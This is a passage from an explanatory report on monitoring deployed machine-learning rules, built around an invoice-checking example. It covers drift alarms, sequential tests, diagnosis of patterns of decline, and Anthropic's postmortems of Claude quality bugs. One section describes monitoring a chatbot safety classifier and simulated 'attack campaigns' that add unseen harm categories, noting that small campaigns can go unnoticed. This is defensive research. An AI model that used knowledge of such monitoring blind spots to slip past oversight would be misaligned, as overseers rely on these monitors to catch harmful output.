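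Late results can bias even a well-chosen sample. Suppose 150 of a month's 200 audits are of clean PDFs, on which the rule is 92% accurate, and 50 are of phone photos, on which it is 68% accurate. If auditors finish the PDFs first, the rule's measured accuracy will be 92% halfway through and 86% at the end. The company should wait until all of a month's audits are back before scoring the rule on that month. If it can't, it should compare the partial score with earlier months' scores at the same stage.

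### Disagreement between versions of a model

The rule may have been failing for weeks by the time a month's audits are complete. Several methods therefore check for signs of failure in unlabelled data, which the company has immediately.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M for ordinary predictive models. It measures how far slightly different versions of a model disagree:

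1. The developer trains the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible predictions for each case.
2. The method takes a batch of held-out cases from the training period and samples many sets of predictions from that range. It records the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the model's normal answers.
3. It repeats this for many batches, which shows how large the disagreement usually gets.
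4. In live use, it calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if the figure is higher than, say, 90% of the earlier ones.

The versions tend to agree on cases like those in the training data and to differ on cases where that data left the answer open. A harmless change in the mix of inputs should therefore set off few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three collections where the model was known to do worse on the new data. With the false alarm rate held below 10%, it detected the problem this often:

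| New data | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at a batch size of 50. An older method, Detectron, caught 82% of those batches, but it needs the original training data and extra training during deployment.

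Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in the half-years that followed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, its performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change.

The method assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. This assumption fails for the supplier that switched to a standard invoice layout in month 8 if the rule's only input is the supplier's name. That input is the same after the switch, so the rule's versions would disagree exactly as much as before.

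### Estimated accuracy on unlabelled data

Pouget and colleagues designed their suitability filter to estimate accuracy itself. They train a logistic regression on labelled held-out cases to estimate the probability that each of a classifier's answers is right, from signals such as the classifier's highest confidence score. The filter averages these probabilities over a labelled test set and over the user's unlabelled data, then compares the two averages. The regression resembles a trust rule, but the filter doesn't use it to sort individual answers.

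The comparison is a *non-inferiority test*, which starts by assuming that the classifier's accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, such as 5 points. The result is "suitable" if the data contradict that assumption strongly enough, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A small sample will therefore usually produce an inconclusive result instead of false reassurance.

Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments with ordinary predictive classifiers, on data that differed naturally between periods, places and groups. On satellite images, their filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3%.

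The estimated probabilities must be accurate on both the old and new data, and Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the two differ. If a classifier starts making confident mistakes, its estimated accuracy can stay high while its real accuracy falls, as happened with the trust signal on Telegram and Reddit. They propose continuing to run quality checks and adjusting the margin, which again requires some labels.

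### Changes in the scores

A simpler alarm compares the distribution of recent scores with that of a normal period. Leong tested this kind of alarm on four safety classifiers, using the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of scores were below 0.2 in the normal period and 45% of the latest 100 are, the statistic is at least 0.25.

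Leong ran 800 simulations with five types of change. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 inputs.

Those changes were drastic, since most replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. A classifier's scores should rise after such a change even if all its verdicts are right, so Leong describes the result as detecting a change in scores, which may not involve a loss of accuracy.

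The method also assumes that scores on normal traffic keep resembling the reference scores. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the threshold. The method also misses any failure that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. For example, if the invoice auditors adopted a stricter standard for dates, more trusted values would count as wrong, but the scores would stay the same.

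### Estimated correctness for each kind of verdict

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor something closer to a trust rule. The monitored system, a safety classifier, labels each exchange with a chatbot "safe" or "unsafe". They train small linear classifiers on its internal activations to estimate the probability that each verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. When a verdict is probably wrong, their system reverses it, whereas a trust rule would flag it.

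The study uses separate estimators for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict lets harmful material through, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. In all 60 comparisons, separate estimators led to better agreement with the policy than a shared one.

The alarm also treats the two kinds separately. For each, it counts the verdicts that have a low estimated probability of being right and goes off when the count stays above its normal level. A monitor that tracked only how much the classifier blocks would miss harmful material that the classifier lets through. The invoice company could likewise keep separate counts of doubtful values among trusted and flagged outputs.

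Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten "attack campaigns", each gradually adding a category of harm that the estimators had not seen in training. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, ten for each category. The new material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic when the alarm went off, so a smaller campaign might go unnoticed for a long time.

Each alarm led to a labelled audit, which supplied new data for refitting the estimators. With a tight limit on labels, refitting restored performance to roughly its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases. When only the supply of suitable examples limited the audit, refitting did so in 87. In the remaining cases, the safety classifier itself would need further training.

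A language model labeled the exchanges by judging them against the policy, and its labels agreed well but not perfectly with human labels. The method also needs access to the classifier's activations and assumes they still indicate which verdicts are wrong. Sandoval and Topcu note that performance can change undetected if the counts of doubtful verdicts stay the same. That would happen, for instance, if the operator tightened its policy without refitting the estimators.

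### Checking often without more false alarms

More frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm, whatever the company monitors. If a test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the company repeats it on new data every month, the risk of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Leong dealt with this problem by simulating 50 streams without any change and setting the threshold so that only about 3% of such streams would ever cross it. On 200 further unchanged streams for each classifier, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, so the calibration was only approximate. It also applies only to streams about as long as the simulated ones.

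*Sequential tests* allow for repeated checking from the start. One kind works like the series of bets in Learn then Bet. Suppose the invoice company wants to know as soon as possible if more than 10% of its trusted values are wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and audits trusted values at random:

- each wrong value doubles the stake
- each right value multiplies the stake by 8/9.

If the true error rate is 10%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the rate is lower, the stake shrinks on average. In both cases, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by *Ville's inequality*. The company can therefore check the stake after every audit, for as many years as it likes, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

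If the error rate rises to 20%, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 70 audits of trusted values, which is two weeks at the current pace. A rise to 14% is harder to detect, because these bets are too large for such a small excess and the stake would usually shrink. Multiplying the stake by 1.4 for each wrong value and 0.956 for each right one would work better, but would still take about 375 audits, or roughly two and a half months. Practical versions adjust the size of the bet as results come in, and the guarantee still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

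A long good period can also slow the test down. If 7% of trusted values are wrong over the first 300 audits, the stake will typically shrink to about a hundred-millionth of its starting value of 1. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the stake would take around 410 audits to return to 1 and another 70 to reach 20. The company can avoid most of this delay by dividing the original stake into twelve parts and starting to bet one part each month. A part that starts just after the jump would take only about 125 audits to reach 20. The total still can't grow on average while the error rate is within the limit, so the 5% guarantee holds for the year.

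The guarantee requires that each audited value have at most a 10% chance of being wrong, given all earlier results. Related mistakes on one badly scanned invoice can break this condition, so auditing only one value per invoice helps.

A fixed limit such as 10% also has an advantage over a comparison with past performance, because the invoice company chooses the limit and doesn't have to estimate it. In one of Leong's betting tests, the reference value was an average of 500 earlier scores. The proof requires the true average, so an error in the estimate can weaken the guarantee.

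Leong cites two better-developed methods. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) use sequential tests to track a deployed model's *risk*, its average error or loss. Their method needs labels and is meant to raise an alarm only when a change in the data does real harm. WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues (2025), ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with past cases. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so bets against that pattern can succeed only by luck. WATCH also reweights past cases to adapt to changes in the mix of inputs (covariate shift), so a moderate change need not set off an alarm.

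### Whether unlabelled signals can replace audits

Researchers differ on how far a company can rely on signals without labels. Pouget and colleagues consider methods that need labels after deployment unsuitable for their purpose, and their filter can approve a classifier without any. Nguyen and colleagues also require a monitor to work without labels. They reason that if each label takes years to arrive or needs a specialist's time, a monitor that depends on labels may react too late to be useful.

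Dolin and colleagues see labels as essential to the final judgement. For clinical models, they propose testing first whether the data have changed and then, using true outcomes, whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. Sandoval and Topcu's alarms also lead to labelled audits, and Nguyen and colleagues list a deeper performance audit among the possible responses to an alarm. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the absence of an alarm is enough to keep trusting a model.

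The evidence suggests that it isn't. Each of the four methods misses some changes that affect correctness, as theory predicts. Auditing only after an alarm has the same weakness, because the supplier's switch to a standard layout would set off no alarm and so lead to no audit. Dolin and colleagues' own test for concept drift compares labelled data from both periods, so someone has to collect labels before anybody knows there is a problem.

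A small, continuous random audit can find such changes, and unlabelled signals can find others much faster. At 3,000 values a month, Leong's average delay of 40 inputs would be less than half a day, compared with two weeks or more for the betting test. The company could audit 200 values every month and temporarily double that number after an alarm. It would have to record the higher chance of selection to keep the weights correct.

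Some organisations can't obtain labels at all. If their monitor raises no alerts, this is evidence that the new data resemble the old in the ways the monitor measures, but it doesn't establish that the rule still works.

### What organisations do in practice

Standards for this kind of monitoring are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST that focuses on generative AI, drew on 87 papers and three workshops. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. One participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," and another was unsure what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also write that it is hard to expand human review as quickly as AI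 systems spread. They leave open how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones. The report collects expert views and doesn't estimate how many organisations monitor their systems.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records. Of those, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for all or most models. Another 18% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that reported no such checks.

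Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that 58.1% of hospitals using these models monitored them after introduction. This doesn't conflict with the 79%, because it comes from the same survey and matches the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

Both figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models continuously, because a hospital that evaluated a model only once after introducing it would count. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. Chang and colleagues weighted each hospital by the inverse of its chance of responding, much as the invoice company weights its audits. But they had to estimate that chance from characteristics such as size and location, so hospitals that answered could still differ from the rest in how carefully they monitor.

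The figure is much lower for medical devices. A review of 692 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 9.0% of the approvals contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues cite this review for a broader claim, that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a surveillance plan for the period after deployment. But a manufacturer could monitor its device without a prospective study. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* also point out that the FDA receives information through non-public channels, such as reports from manufacturers. The share of devices that are monitored could therefore be considerably higher than 9%.

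## What different patterns of decline indicate

When a company scores the same frozen rule every month, the pattern of the scores can suggest what went wrong. The series below are invented for the invoice rule and leave out chance variation to keep the patterns clear. Real scores from 200 audits a month would vary around these values by several points, so the company first has to check whether performance has really declined.

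### Whether accuracy has really fallen

Suppose the rule was 86% accurate on the 300 held-back outputs from months 1 to 6 and is 80% accurate on the 200 outputs audited in month 8. Taken alone, month 8 has a 95% confidence interval of 74.5% to 85.5%, which just excludes 86%. But the 86% is an estimate too. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 300 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 3.5 points.

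The interval for the fall therefore runs from −0.8 to 12.8 points, so chance alone could explain the fall. A second month at 80% would narrow the interval to between 0.5 and 11.5 points. These figures treat outputs as independent. If outputs within a month are correlated as assumed earlier, the interval for a single month would extend about 20 points either way.

For models that predict which borrowers will default, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) compares such an interval with zero and with the size of fall at which the bank would act. If the whole interval lies beyond this limit, the bank looks for causes. If the interval excludes zero but includes the limit, the bank monitors more often.

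If the invoice company's limit is a 5-point fall, its interval after one month includes both zero and the limit. Wang's list of outcomes omits this case, but the sensible response is again to audit more. Wang's standard for confirming a fall, that the whole interval be above the limit, is also too strict for small samples. The 300 held-back outputs alone leave a margin of almost 4 points, so the interval for an observed 6-point fall would extend below 5 however many later audits the company did.

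### An immediate fall and then a plateau

The rule is 91% accurate on its training data and 86% accurate in every month from 8 to 12. The usual cause of such a gap is that the rule was selected for its accuracy on the training data, which would mean it was never 91% accurate on other data.

Something could also have changed between month 6 and month 8. For example, clerks may have started to respond to the flags, or the provider may have updated the invoice reader. The company can test for this by scoring the rule on the same-period held-out set. If the rule scores 86% there too, its score has not dropped since. If it scores 91%, the company should look for a change around the time the rule went live.

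A company that kept no held-out set can still make one if it has stored its invoices and the values the AI originally read from them. It can do this by auditing a random sample of the outputs from months 1 to 6 that nobody checked at the time.

### A slow slope

Accuracy falls by one percentage point a month, from 86% in month 8 to 80% in month 14. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes gradual decline as a major problem for models in use, often caused by changing inputs.

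The company can test that explanation by reweighting its recent audits to match the old mix of invoices. Suppose photos have gradually risen from 25% to 50% of invoices, and the rest are PDFs. Each recent photo gets a weight of 0.5 and each recent PDF a weight of 1.5. If the weighted accuracy is 86%, the changed mix explains the fall. If it is still 80%, the rule now does worse on the same kinds of invoice.

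The next check is to refit the rule on recent data and compare it with the frozen rule on recent outputs that neither has seen. This comparison is needed because recent invoices may simply be harder to judge. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) makes the same point about diagnostic models. Their performance also varies with the difficulty of the cases, so the loss due to a shift is the gap between the old model and the best model for the new data.

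Applying the refitted rule to the old held-out set adds further information. These are three possible results:

| What happened | Frozen rule, old data | Frozen rule, recent data | Refitted rule, old data | Refitted rule, recent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link between conditions and errors changed | 86% | 80% | 77% | 86% |
| Recent invoices are harder to judge | 86% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| The frozen rule lacked a condition that works in both periods | 86% | 80% | 87% | 86% |

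In the second row, refitting would not help. In the first, the company should keep the old rule on file in case the old conditions return. But a score of 77% on old data could also mean that the refit had too few examples of older kinds of invoice. *TRACE* (2026) warns that a retrained model's performance on its original population can change unpredictably even when the link between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. It attributes the change to the shift in inputs, the change in the model, and ordinary generalization error on both the old and the new data.

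Several small, abrupt drops can also look like a gradual decline. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to be brief. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. To isolate the third change, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions and measured each line's effect on a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

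The invoice company would miss such steps if it plotted only the overall average. Separate plots for each customer, software version and type of invoice would make them easier to see.

### A step on one date

If accuracy is 86% through month 10 and 80% from month 11 onwards, the sudden, lasting drop suggests a system update or a changed data feed. It could also have other causes, such as a large new supplier starting on the same date or the auditors adopting a stricter standard.

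The company can tell these causes apart with a fixed set of reference invoices whose true values it knows. Every week, it runs the set through the current system and applies the frozen rule to the results. The invoices never change, so a lasting difference beyond normal run-to-run variation must come from the system. If the results haven't changed, the company should examine the new invoices and the audit standard. The check covers only the steps that the reference invoices pass through, so a run that starts from stored images cannot reveal a fault in the scanner.

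For hosted language models, a basic version of this check costs very little. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the most likely next tokens. These fluctuate even between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so a simple comparison would raise constant false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues instead test whether the difference is larger than the usual noise:

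1. Collect several responses from before and after a possible change, for example ten of each.
2. Average each token's log probability within each group, and measure how far apart the two sets of averages are.
3. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large as the real one.

The test could detect changes as small as one step of further training in deliberately altered copies of five open models. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the two alternatives tested. The researchers also followed 189 live services for more than four months. They found 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes per service a year at six providers.

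The test does not identify the source of a change or show whether answers became less accurate, so the company still needs its reference invoices. It also requires the model's probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on one large gateway supplied them.

The date of a step decline can also suggest the wrong cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025. Complaints spiked on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share of misrouted requests. That share reached 16% in the worst hour. Two more bugs had been introduced on 25 and 26 August, and the company's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. An engineer who matched the spike to recent changes would have found the load-balancing change but not the underlying routing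 bug.

### A fall that returns each year

Over two years, the rule is 86% accurate in most months but 79% in both Januaries. Year-end statements and corrected invoices may arrive then and make the rule less accurate. Alternatively, the January rush may overload the invoice reader's servers.

The company can rerun January's stored invoices in July. If the rule still misjudges them, the invoices are the likely cause. If the reader and the rule now handle them as well as other invoices, the problem was in how the system worked in January.

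One year of data is not enough to distinguish a seasonal decline from a temporary fault, and two years give only weak evidence. If each year had one bad month for unrelated reasons, the two would fall in the same calendar month by chance one time in twelve. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, points out that tests that detect only changes in the data often cannot tell a seasonal change from a parsing error, and that better diagnosis can prevent unnecessary retraining. A company that refits its rule in February on January's invoices may get a rule suited to January rather than to the months ahead.

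### A fall in one group of suppliers

Overall accuracy falls from 86% to 83%. Among construction suppliers, who account for 15% of outputs, it falls from 86% to 66%, while accuracy for every other group is unchanged. This suggests a cause specific to construction suppliers, such as a new invoice template used across the trade.

A low score in one group may also be due to chance, noticed only because somebody looked at many groups and picked out the worst. Suppose the rule's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 groups, with 30 audits per group. There is still a 72% chance that at least one group scores 67% or lower. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, a group would count as worse than the rest only if 16 or fewer of its 30 verdicts (53%) were correct. A simpler check is to audit another random sample from the suspicious group alone.

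*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) builds this protection into a search for affected groups. Before the search, an expert sets the smallest group size and the smallest drop in performance worth finding. The method uses one part of the data to find a group for which performance seems to have dropped, and a separate part to test whether it did. If the test confirms the drop, the method then tests which inputs could explain it.

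The researchers applied the method to an ordinary predictive model of hospital readmissions that had moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but in a group containing 41.8% of the new patients it fell by 15.4%. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the difference, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant fall in any group.

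The method needs a lot of data. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a change in the link between inputs and outcomes in only 56% of trials. With 600 later audits, the invoice company would detect only large falls in large groups.

### Steady accuracy with more errors among trusted outputs

| | Month 8 | Month 9 | Month 10 | Month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rule | 86% | 86% | 85% | 85% |
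| Error among trusted outputs | 7% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| Coverage | 71% | 68% | 64% | 61% |

In this case, the invoice reader has become less reliable. Its error rate has risen from 25% to 40%, while the rule still catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 12% of correct outputs.

A rule that has become too lenient could produce almost the same first two rows. Suppose the reader is still wrong on 25% of outputs, but an update has raised all its confidence scores. If the rule now misses 43% of errors and flags only 4% of correct outputs, the rule's accuracy is 86% and the error among trusted outputs is 13%.

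Coverage can distinguish an unreliable reader from a lenient rule without any labels. It falls to 61% when the reader makes more errors and rises to 83% when the rule becomes lenient. The lenient rule needs a new threshold, but the reader itself needs repair because a stricter threshold would reduce coverage even further.

### More false alarms with unchanged detection

The rule still catches 80% of errors, but its false alarm rate has risen from 12% to 20%, which lowers its accuracy from 86% to 80%. If all confidence scores had dropped together, the rule would probably also catch more errors. It doesn't, so correct outputs have probably begun to resemble incorrect ones.

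Suppose the rule flags blurred scans from new suppliers. The company may have many new suppliers whose blurred invoices the invoice reader can handle, or a failing database lookup may be making old suppliers appear new. Checking a few dozen flagged suppliers against past payments would show which is happening.

The distinction matters because the usual corrections assume one cause or the other. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one scenario, users became less active. In another, a failed lookup recorded zero activity for half of them. The researchers then estimated the model's F1 score without new labels, and measured how far each estimate was from the truth:

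| What really happened | Assuming no change | Assuming users changed | Assuming a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The lookup failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An estimate that assumed the wrong cause was worse than one that assumed nothing had changed. Reweighting, the method in the third column, fails after a broken lookup because it treats active users with missing records as inactive.

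Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the fault on old labelled data. If the supplier history lookup now fails for 30% of invoices, the company blanks the supplier history in a random 30% of its old audits, applies the rule and scores it. The difference from the original score estimates how much a repair would recover. The company must have recorded which lookups failed, and the estimate applies to current invoices only if the company also adjusts for changes in the mix of invoices.

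A monitor that examines inputs one at a time may miss the cause of a decline. In *FMMO* (2026), a small change in people's recorded ages raised a model's false alarm rate, but a detector that checked each input separately missed the change.

If resetting the threshold restores both the old false alarm rate and the old detection rate, the score still ranks outputs well. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector trained on sensor readings from 2015 whose false alarms gradually increased. Recalibrating it on 2017 readings did not solve the problem, but a model retrained on those readings did not show a similar shift in 2019. The paper presents this as indirect evidence that the link between inputs and outcomes had changed. That is plausible, but unfamiliar inputs can also damage a ranking, so a failed recalibration does not rule them out.

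### An apparent improvement

Accuracy rises from 86% to 91% without any change to the rule, because the share of audited outputs that come from photos falls from 25% to 5%. Accuracy is still 92% on PDFs and 68% on photos.

Suppliers may have stopped sending photos, which would mean the cases really are easier. But if photos still make up 25% of all outputs, the auditors have not finished the difficult ones. The company knows the type of every invoice, so it can tell which explanation is right by comparing the audited outputs with all outputs from the same month.

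Reweighting to the old mix gives 86% in both cases. This estimate is imprecise because 200 audits would include only 10 photos, each counted five times. The standard error is about 4 points, so the company should audit more photos before drawing conclusions about them.

### Dividing a loss among several causes

Often more than one thing has changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a model's loss of performance into three parts. Suppose the invoice rule's fall from 86% to 80% looks like this:

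| Type of invoice | Share before | Share now | Accuracy before | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 75% | 50% | 92% | 88% |
| Phone photo | 25% | 25% | 68% | 68% |
| Screenshot | 0% | 25% | none | 76% |

The method constructs a *shared mix* of the cases that are common in both periods. If a type's share was p before and is q now, its weight is proportional to pq / (p + q). Here that gives 71% PDFs and 29% photos. The calculation then moves from the old data to the new in three steps:

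1. With the old accuracies, moving from the old mix to the shared mix lowers overall accuracy from 86% to 84.9%. These 1.1 points come from meeting more of the cases that were already hard.
2. Keeping the shared mix but using the new accuracies lowers it to 82.1%. These 2.8 points come from a changed link between inputs and errors.
3. Moving to the new mix lowers it to 80%. These 2.1 points come from cases that were rare or absent before.

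Real data have too many inputs for such a table, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which period each case comes from. They give the most weight to cases whose period it cannot predict.

The tests used ordinary predictive models of employment, with held-out data on both sides so that overfitting would not be mistaken for a shift. One model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66% accurate on the general population. The third part accounted for most of its decline, and training on all ages raised its accuracy to 73%. When young people were over-represented in the training data but not the only group, the first part was larger. In that case, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without collecting more.

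*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates this idea to the Oaxaca–Blinder method, which economists have used since 1973 to explain differences between groups.

How much of a decline is attributed to each change depends on the order in which the changes are applied in the calculation. Suppose photos rise from 25% to 50% of invoices and the rule's accuracy on them drops from 68% to 60%, and overall accuracy falls from 86% to 76%. The change in mix accounts for 6 of the 10 points if it is applied first and 8 if it is applied second. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the *Shapley value*, which averages over all possible orders and here assigns 7 points to the mix and 3 to the lower accuracy. Dividing a loss among individual inputs in this way requires knowing which inputs influence which others, which is hard in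 practice according to *A hierarchical decomposition*.

Wang checks possible causes of a decline in a fixed order. After ruling out chance, the procedure removes groups that exist in only one period, then adjusts for the mix of groups and for other inputs. It attributes any remaining decline to deterioration of the model. These adjustments explained the whole decline in a simulation where only the customers changed. They explained none of it when the only change was that the model became worse at separating good borrowers from bad.

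In the second simulation, Wang gave both periods identical inputs, so a classifier guessing the period should have had an AUROC of 0.5, but it had 0.644. The likely reason is that Wang scored the classifier on its own training cases, so a diagnostic tool can have a same-period gap too.

### Why a pattern does not prove a cause

All these methods can use only recorded inputs. Cai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by leaving education out of a model trained in West Virginia and applied in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The link between the model's inputs and employment seemed to differ between the states. Adding education raised the model's accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. The apparent difference in that link came largely from the difference in education levels, which the original model didn't include.

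When two events happen on the same date, the series also looks the same as if only one had happened. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) describes a procedure for tracing an alert from the model to its data pipeline and then to the outside world. Even this procedure can fail to find the cause, because a hidden factor, such as a recent product release, may be responsible.

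The strongest evidence comes from undoing one suspected change and leaving everything else alone. If the company repairs the lookup for a random half of its invoices, and false alarms fall to 12% in that half but stay at 20% in the other, the broken lookup was a cause. For changes that nobody can undo, such as a new supplier's arrival, the company has to rely on several checks that point to the same cause.

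### Choosing a response

| Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|
| Chance could explain the fall | Keep the rule and collect more audits |
| The training score was too high | Plan on the held-out score, and keep the rule if that is good enough |
| Scores have moved but still rank outputs well | Reset the threshold |
| Conditions no longer match the errors, and a refit does better | Refit |
| The rule fails for one group or season | Restrict its scope and send those outputs to clerks |
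| An update or data feed is at fault | Repair it or return to the old version |
| No refit beats simple baselines, or errors exceed the limit and nobody knows why | Withdraw the rule |

The company should generally choose the smallest change that fixes the problem. Resetting a threshold needs fewer labels than refitting and keeps the conditions that were already tested. Refitting for everyone can also harm groups that had no problem. In another of Singh and colleagues' studies, a model that predicts public health insurance had an AUROC of 0.692 after moving from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining the model for everyone raised the AUROC to 0.730, and changing the model only for the affected group raised it to 0.748. The confidence intervals for these two results overlap, but retraining for everyone also made predictions worse in some other groups.

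Problems caused by updates may be easier to prevent than to diagnose. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatically blocking any new version that fails set standards until someone has reviewed it. This works only if the company can stay on the old version in the meantime. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh, different set, since a system can pass the familiar cases and fail on new ones.

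A new threshold or a refit needs its own test on later outputs. Restricting the rule's scope is safer if new audits confirm which group is affected. If construction suppliers account for the decline, sending all their values to clerks reduces coverage by at most 15 points and leaves the other verdicts unchanged.

A company can withdraw a rule before it has fully diagnosed the decline. During the 2025 incident, Anthropic could not reproduce one of the bugs on a model that might have been affected, but reversed the change there as a precaution. The invoice company can likewise send every value to clerks, or as many of the riskiest as they can handle, while it investigates. If errors among trusted outputs are above the 10% limit, the company will make more wrong payments each week it waits for a firmer diagnosis.
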